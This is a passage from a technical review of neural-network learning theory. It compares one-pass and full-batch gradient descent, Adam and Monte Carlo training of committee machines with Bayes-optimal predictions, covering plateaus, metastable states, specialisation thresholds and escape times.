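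Truncating the quadratic function, so that no label can be very large, solves the problem. Full-batch descent then finds the hidden direction from order $d$ examples, while one-pass descent still needs $d\log d$ for the same function. In a second setting, with squared error and very small initial weights, descent provably recovers the direction exactly from order $d$ examples in about $\log d$ steps. Each step passes through the same data, so the logarithmic factor increases the computation but not the number of examples.

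This proves that reusing data can help when there is one hidden unit. Committees are harder to analyse because the weights already depend on the training examples when those examples are reused. Coolen and Saad (2000), in *Dynamics of Learning with Restricted Training Sets*, note that when the training set is proportional to $d$, the activations on training examples are no longer Gaussian, so Saad and Solla's equations fail. Theorists then use dynamical mean-field theory, which also tracks how the state at one time depends on all earlier times. Gabrié and colleagues describe its equations as much more complicated.

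*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) uses this theory and, according to Kovačević and colleagues, derives sharp thresholds for full-batch descent on targets with several hidden directions, including committees of fixed width. Each threshold is the amount of data at which descent recovers the first group of directions that is not trivial to find. These thresholds are much closer counterparts to the critical values of the Bayes-optimal theory than the length of a one-pass plateau is, because the thresholds and the critical values both refer to a fixed dataset. Zhou and colleagues leave open the effect of reusing data in wide committees.

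### Plateau and phase transition

The plateau in training looks much like the unspecialised phase of the equilibrium theory. Biehl and colleagues describe the equilibrium transitions of soft committees as the counterparts of these plateaus and attribute both to the permutation symmetry of the hidden units.

However, the student stays unspecialised for different reasons in the equilibrium theory and in one-pass training. In the equilibrium theory, the reason is the large number of unspecialised weight settings that fit a fixed dataset reasonably well. One-pass training has no fixed dataset and hence no posterior over weights. At a small learning rate, the student follows the slope of the generalisation error, and it stays near the unspecialised state only because that state is a saddle with a very small slope around it. With three or more erf units, the equilibrium transition is a jump between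 two valleys separated by a ridge, but one-pass training crosses no ridge and leaves the plateau in the same gradual way as with two units.

The plateaus also differ in height. For many erf units with the same output scaling, the plateau error is 0.015 at equilibrium, twice its value in one-pass training at a small learning rate. The student's weight vectors have fixed length at equilibrium, whereas gradient descent shortens them until the units are almost linear, which removes the student's own contribution to the error.

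We therefore cannot infer the critical amount of data from the length of the plateau. Halving the learning rate doubles that length, and a more symmetric start increases it, but neither affects what an optimal learner could infer from the same examples. The length also depends on the update rule. *Functional Optimisation of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks* derives a rule that lowers the error as fast as possible, and this rule produces far shorter plateaus than ordinary gradient descent. We also cannot infer the training time from the critical amount of data, because that amount does not depend on the learning rate or the initial weights.

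The two theories give the same dependence on width in one case, that of a large erf committee. The committee leaves the plateau after about $K^2d\ln d$ examples if the learning rate is of order $1/K$, and its unspecialised equilibrium state loses stability at order $K^2d$ examples. Both numbers are large because a slight specialisation does little to improve the predictions of a committee with many S-shaped units.

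## Gradient training on a fixed dataset, compared with the theory

The Bayes-optimal theory gives the lowest error that a fixed dataset allows, and its metastable solutions suggest where training on it might get stuck. Barbier and colleagues tested this by training students from random starting weights, using networks as wide as their input. Monte Carlo sampling and Adam both got stuck near the universal solution, where the student has learned at most a quadratic approximation of the teacher. When all the teacher's readouts are equal, the time to escape seems to grow exponentially with the input dimension.

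### Monte Carlo from random weights

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws from the exact posterior if it runs for long enough, so a run that misses the specialised solution was too short. Barbier and colleagues tried it on two networks with $\gamma=\frac12$ and label noise $\Delta=0.1$. One had ReLU units and four-valued readouts at $\alpha_2=3$, and the other had tanh(2x) units and equal readouts at $\alpha_2=2.5$. In both, the specialised solution describes the optimal learner. They repeated each experiment for several input dimensions, with ten datasets for each.

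The error fell quickly to the universal value. In the larger networks it abruptly levelled off there, and only much later fell slowly towards the specialised value. This plateau became longer as $d$ grew.

These errors are half the squared error of the sampler's current network. At equilibrium, the Nishimori identity makes this equal to the error of the posterior mean, but a trapped sampler is not at equilibrium. Barbier and colleagues assume that the identity also holds within a metastable state, so that the teacher still looks like another network drawn from that state. They measured deviations from the identity during the runs and found that it held both on the plateau and at the end. During the rapid descent before the plateau, half the squared error is only a rough estimate of the posterior mean's error.

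The plateau was the same when the teacher's weights were binary but the sampler used a Gaussian prior, as expected from a solution that depends only on the weights' mean and variance. Samplers with the correct binary prior did worse. They specialised only when they started near the teacher's weights. From random starts, they did not even reach the universal error over part of the range of $\alpha_2$, although GAMP-RIE, the message-passing algorithm for wide networks, did. Barbier and colleagues suspect glassiness, a landscape with so many separate traps that the sampler barely moves.

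The waiting times are exponential in $d$ and not in $d^2$, even though the free entropy of a wide network is measured per $d^2$. This is likely because the units can specialise one by one. At $\alpha_2=2.5$ the tanh network has five examples per weight, above the 3.9 at which a single unit can specialise while the others do not. The sampler then has to cross a barrier that involves only that unit's $d$ weights.

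### How fast the escape time grows

To measure the growth, Barbier and colleagues trained ReLU students with Adam at $\alpha_2=5$, $\gamma=\frac12$ and $\Delta=10^{-4}$, with the readouts fixed at the teacher's values. They counted the updates until the test error, smoothed over ten updates, first dropped below 0.008, 0.010 or 0.012, all below the universal error of about 0.0122 in this setting. For each $d$ they tried batches of $n/4$, $n/8$ and so on, and kept the fastest. They fitted the times with an exponential, $e^{ad+b}$, and with a power law, $ad^b$.

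They did the same for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, with an activation made of a quadratic and a cubic Hermite polynomial, at $\alpha_2=1$ and $\Delta=0.1$. Here they tracked $R_2$, the agreement between the student's and the teacher's quadratic parts, because the error of one sample has no fixed relation to the optimal error away from equilibrium.

The table gives the $\chi^2$ of each fit, which measures how far the points lie from the curve relative to their error bars. A smaller value means a better fit. Each cell lists three values, one for each of three thresholds.

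| Algorithm | Readouts | Exponential fit | Power-law fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | all equal | 5.57, 9.00, 21.1 | 32.3, 26.5, 61.1 |
| Adam | ±1 | 4.51, 6.84, 12.7 | 12.0, 17.4, 16.0 |
| Adam | uniform | 5.08, 1.44, 4.21 | 8.26, 8.57, 3.82 |
| Adam | Gaussian | 2.66, 0.76, 3.02 | 0.55, 2.31, 1.36 |
| Monte Carlo | all equal | 2.22, 1.47, 1.14 | 8.01, 7.25, 6.35 |
| Monte Carlo | ±1 | 1.88, 2.12, 1.70 | 8.10, 7.70, 8.57 |
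| Monte Carlo | Gaussian | 0.66, 0.44, 0.26 | 0.62, 0.53, 0.39 |

For equal and ±1 readouts, the exponential fits better at every threshold and for both algorithms. For Gaussian readouts, the better fit changes with the threshold, and Barbier and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

The two laws are hard to tell apart over a small range of $d$. Suppose the training time grows tenfold between $d=100$ and $d=200$. At $d=150$, an exponential predicts 3.2 times the value at $d=100$ and a power law predicts 3.8 times, a difference that variation between runs can easily hide. The fits for equal readouts are therefore reasonable evidence for exponential growth, but they don't prove that it continues in much larger networks.

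Several results suggest that training is easier with Gaussian readouts. In the setting of the Adam runs, the theory predicts that specialisation starts at $\alpha_2=0.22$ for equal readouts, 0.12 for ±1 readouts and 0.02 for Gaussian ones. The units with the largest readouts can therefore start specialising early, and the learning curves were smoother with Gaussian readouts. The Adam students that Nguyen and Barbier trained on power-law readouts also came close to the optimal error. These results do not establish how training time grows with $d$.

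Fixing the readouts at the teacher's values sped up Adam in the equal-readout case. Students then specialised after roughly 10,000 to 100,000 updates. They took at least ten times as long when they also learned the readouts, although they could end with a lower error. Fixing the readouts made almost no difference for Monte Carlo.

The Monte Carlo runs that did escape settled at a value of $R_2$ about 1 per cent from the prediction. The activation in these runs has a quadratic part, so the theory may be only approximate for them, but the small size of the networks could also explain the difference.

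### Where Adam stops

In their main Adam experiments, Barbier and colleagues again used $\alpha_2=5$, $\gamma=\frac12$ and $\Delta=10^{-4}$, which gives ten examples per weight. The teacher's readouts were equal, and the student learned its own. The initial learning rate was 0.01, and each batch contained a quarter of the dataset. The student minimised the plain squared error, and adding weight decay did not change the results qualitatively. All results are averages over ten datasets.

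Adam also reached a plateau quickly and left it only after a time that grew with $d$. The height of the plateau depended on the activation:

| Units | Universal error | Adam's plateau |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.0122 | twice the universal error, about 0.024 |
| tanh(2x) | 0.103 | close to the universal error |

The optimal error for ReLU in this setting is about 0.000011, so the data contain enough information to reduce the error on Adam's plateau by a factor of about 2,000.

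The factor of two for ReLU is the usual ratio between the Gibbs and Bayes-optimal errors, applied here to the metastable state. The argument extends to the average output of $s$ independent students. If the outputs in that state have variance $V$ for a given input, the teacher's deviation from the mean still contributes $V$ to the squared error, but the students' average contributes only $V/s$. The total is

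$$V+\frac Vs=\frac{s+1}{s}\,V.$$

The average of $V$ over inputs is the universal error, and setting $s=1$ gives the factor of two. Barbier and colleagues confirmed the rule for Monte Carlo by averaging the outputs of several samples from the plateau. They did not halve the error of a student trained with Adam, because it is also a single network.

By the same argument, a tanh student should have an error of about 0.206, which matches the error of a single Monte Carlo sample. Adam's error is only a little over half that. Barbier and colleagues attribute this to tanh having no quadratic part. Without specialising, the student can learn only the linear part of the teacher, so it acts as a linear model fitted to noisy data. Such a model has only $d$ parameters to learn from order $d^2$ examples, so one good fit is about as accurate as an average over many.

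This explains why the linear part causes no error, but the student's hidden units also produce cubic and higher terms. In a posterior sample, these terms are unrelated to the teacher's and add another 0.103 to the error. Adam must have suppressed them. It can probably do this by making the hidden weights small and the readouts large, since a tanh unit is almost linear when its input is small. A posterior sample cannot have such weights, because the prior fixes their typical size. One-pass gradient descent lowers the plateau of narrow erf committees in a similar way.

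A ReLU student can't shrink its higher-order terms relative to the quadratic part this way, because scaling a unit's weights by a positive factor scales its output without changing its shape. When the student learns the quadratic part, it therefore also produces higher-order terms. The teacher's and the student's higher-order terms contribute 0.0113 each to the plateau, or 0.0225 out of 0.024.

### Students with more units than the teacher

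The rule for averages suggests a way to improve a trapped ReLU student. Barbier and colleagues used Adam to train students of different widths on data from a teacher with 100 units, at $d=200$, $\alpha_2=4$ and $\Delta=0.03$. The widest student had 500 units and 100,000 first-layer weights, still fewer than the 160,000 examples.

The plateau fell as the students became wider, and its height followed the rule $(s+1)/s$, where $s$ is the student's width divided by the teacher's. In this setting the universal error is about 0.015, which gives:

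| Student's width | $s$ | Factor $(s+1)/s$ | Predicted plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 0.030 |
| 500 | 5 | 1.2 | 0.018 |
| very large | ∞ | 1 | 0.015 |

Barbier and colleagues suggest that a student with 500 units in effect contains five independent students of 100 units each, and that its readouts average their outputs. Extra width thus gives one network most of the benefit of averaging over the metastable state. However, even the widest students stayed above the universal error and did not reach the specialised solution during the runs.

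Nearly the same factor follows without assuming that Adam samples from a posterior. The teacher has equal readouts, so all its units contribute equally to the constant and quadratic parts of the output. A student with five times as many units can match these parts if each of its units contributes a fifth as much. The higher-order terms of different units are nearly uncorrelated, so their variances add. There are five times as many terms, each with a variance 25 times smaller, so the total variance is one fifth as large. Together with the teacher's own higher-order terms, this gives $1+\frac15=1.2$ times $G(1)$, which makes up about three quarters of the universal error here. The experiment confirms that width averages out the student's own noise, but it is weaker evidence that Adam draws independent networks from a posterior.

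### Two hidden layers

With two hidden layers, Monte Carlo and Adam get stuck at different solutions. Barbier and colleagues trained tanh students with $\gamma=\frac12$ for both layers, $\alpha_2=4$ and equal readouts. Monte Carlo got below the universal error of about 0.30 and stopped near 0.20, where the theory has a metastable solution with exactly this error. The overlaps confirmed that the student had recovered part of the first layer and none of the second. The runs began to descend to full specialisation only at $d=50$.

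The first layer probably has an advantage because its effective readouts are unequal, so its strongest units can specialise first, as in a network with one hidden layer and Gaussian readouts.

As $d$ grew, Adam stopped at the universal error and did not find the partly specialised state. Label noise cannot explain the difference from the Monte Carlo runs, because the noise variance was lower for Adam ($10^{-4}$) than for Monte Carlo (0.2). Barbier and colleagues do not explain the difference.

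### Narrow committees

Pérez Ortiz and colleagues made a similar comparison for committees much narrower than their input. They used the replica method to predict the typical result of Langevin dynamics, a noisy form of gradient descent, at any temperature. In the zero-temperature limit, the theory describes typical networks with the lowest possible training loss, including the weight-decay term. Ordinary gradient descent is not guaranteed to find such a network.

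The experiments tested both methods with ten hidden units and 500 inputs on noiseless labels. For Langevin dynamics, each point is an average over 500 samples. The experiments used a single dataset, so they don't show how much the results vary between datasets.

At moderate temperature ($\beta=10$), Langevin runs with ReLU units agreed closely with the predicted errors and overlaps, even though the theory assumes a large number of hidden units. With erf units, students that started near the teacher's weights followed the specialised solution from the smallest amount of data at which it exists, while students with random starts specialised only with more data than the theory predicts for the transition. This delay is expected if the unspecialised state traps them, although Pérez Ortiz and colleagues note that a full explanation may need replica symmetry breaking.

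They then lowered the temperature ($\beta=10^4$), with weak weight decay ($\lambda=0.01$), and compared Langevin dynamics with plain full-batch gradient descent. With little data, both methods ended in the memorisation state, where different students resemble each other but not the teacher. Both methods' errors matched the theory of typical minimisers. With enough data, gradient descent also reached the predicted specialised error.

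In between, gradient descent lagged behind the theory, specialising only at about 2.3 examples per weight for ReLU and 2.5 for erf (11,500 and 12,500 examples for the 5,000 weights). The optimal learner recovers the teacher exactly from about 5,000 examples, and as weight decay weakens, the threshold for typical minimisers approaches the same value. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may be attracted to atypical networks, which are too rare to appear in the theory.

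This delay is milder than the theory predicts for wide erf committees, where the unspecialised state becomes unstable only when $n$ is of order $K^2d$. But ten hidden units are too few to distinguish $K^2d$ from $Kd$ convincingly. Random weight vectors in 500 dimensions also have overlaps of about 0.045, not far below the $1/K=0.1$ that an unspecialised student can reach, so the students' hidden units were by chance substantially more aligned with some teacher units than with others at the start.

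They also tested classification with the hinge loss, which penalises the student for labels it gets wrong or only barely right. The predicted accuracy again matched that of Langevin dynamics. These runs started near the teacher's weights, so they confirm the accuracy of the specialised solution but don't show whether training can find it.

Annesi and colleagues used gradient descent to train tree committees, which have no matching problem. They used 20 erf units and 2,000 inputs, and averaged the results over 20 runs. For regression with weak weight decay, the error closely followed the curve predicted by their theory of typical minimisers, falling almost to zero once there was more than one example per weight. There was no delay like the one in fully connected committees. This suggests that the delay comes from matching units, although the two experiments also differ in their readouts and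 number of units.

Annesi and colleagues also asked whether a flat minimum, where the loss changes little when the weights change, indicates good generalisation. In regression, the average and largest curvature of the training loss both fell as more data lowered the test error. In classification, this held only with few examples per weight. Curvature and test error were essentially unrelated in an intermediate range, and with abundant data flatter minima could have higher test error. Because they compared minima for different amounts of data, not different minima for the same dataset, the results do not directly test the usual claim that flatter minima generalise better. They do mean that flatness cannot replace the overlaps as a measure of what a trained committee has learned.

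### Does gradient training sample the posterior?

Barbier and colleagues take the ReLU results as support for work that treats stochastic gradient descent as an approximate Bayesian sampler, and they extend the idea to Adam. The claim has to be about the metastable state, because in the cases with a plateau nearly all of the full posterior's weight is on specialised networks that Adam does not reach. A trained student would then be a typical network from the part of the posterior where it is trapped.

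The plateau at twice the universal error fits this well, as do two other results. Narrow committees trained by gradient descent ended up with the error of typical minimisers, and in Ahr and colleagues' simulations from the 1990s, stochastic gradient descent stopped at states that the thermal theory also contains. But matching an average error is a weak test of sampling, since very different distributions over networks can have the same average error.

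The tanh students are an exception. They do better than a draw from the metastable state, so they cannot be typical draws from it. With two hidden layers, Adam does not reach a state that a posterior sampler reaches.

Another difference appears in networks with quadratic units. Maillard and colleagues had found that gradient descent resembled sampling in these networks, but with noisy labels and little regularisation its error stayed above the Bayes-optimal error. Barbier and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Vittorio Erba and co-workers that establishes a gap between optimisers and Bayesian estimators for quadratic units. A gap alone does not rule out sampling, because a single posterior draw has twice the optimal error. But if trained students were independent posterior draws, averaging many of them would close the gap.

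For quadratic units with equal readouts, averaging the predictions of training runs that reach the lowest loss changes nothing when the student is at least as wide as its input and there are more than about $d^2/2$ examples. The student's output depends on the weights only through the matrix $S$, and the training loss is a convex function of $S$. With that many examples, the loss has a single minimum in $S$, so all these runs find the same $S$ and make the same predictions. When the labels are noisy, the posterior is still spread over many matrices, because it depends on the prior and the noise level, which a plain training loss does not contain.

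The sampling picture is therefore a good guide to the error of trapped ReLU students, but not a general description of gradient training.

### How the predictions fared

| Prediction | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold.** In a noiseless narrow committee, one example per weight is enough to recover the teacher | Gradient descent with ten units, Pérez Ortiz and colleagues | Specialised later, at about 2.3 (ReLU) and 2.5 (erf) examples per weight |
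| **Threshold.** In a wide ReLU network with equal readouts and little noise, specialisation is optimal from $\alpha_2=0.22$ | Adam at $\alpha_2=5$, Barbier and colleagues | Still delayed by a plateau that lengthens with $d$ |
| **Plateau height.** Half the error of one sample equals the universal error | Monte Carlo from random starts, one hidden layer | Confirmed for ReLU and tanh |
| **Plateau height.** A single trained network has twice the universal error | Adam, one hidden layer | Confirmed for ReLU; for tanh the error is about half the prediction |
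| **Plateau height.** A student $s$ times as wide as the teacher has $(s+1)/s$ times the universal error | Adam with ReLU students of up to 500 units | Confirmed, without specialisation |
| **Order of learning.** Units with large readouts come first | Adam with power-law readouts, Nguyen and Barbier | Consistent: the units left unlearned were the weakest |
| **Order of learning.** The first hidden layer comes before the second | Random starts, two layers of tanh units | Monte Carlo learned the first layer only; Adam learned neither at larger $d$ |
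| **Time.** Escape from a metastable state takes exponentially long in $d$ | Fits for Adam and Monte Carlo | Supported for equal and ±1 readouts; undecided for Gaussian readouts |
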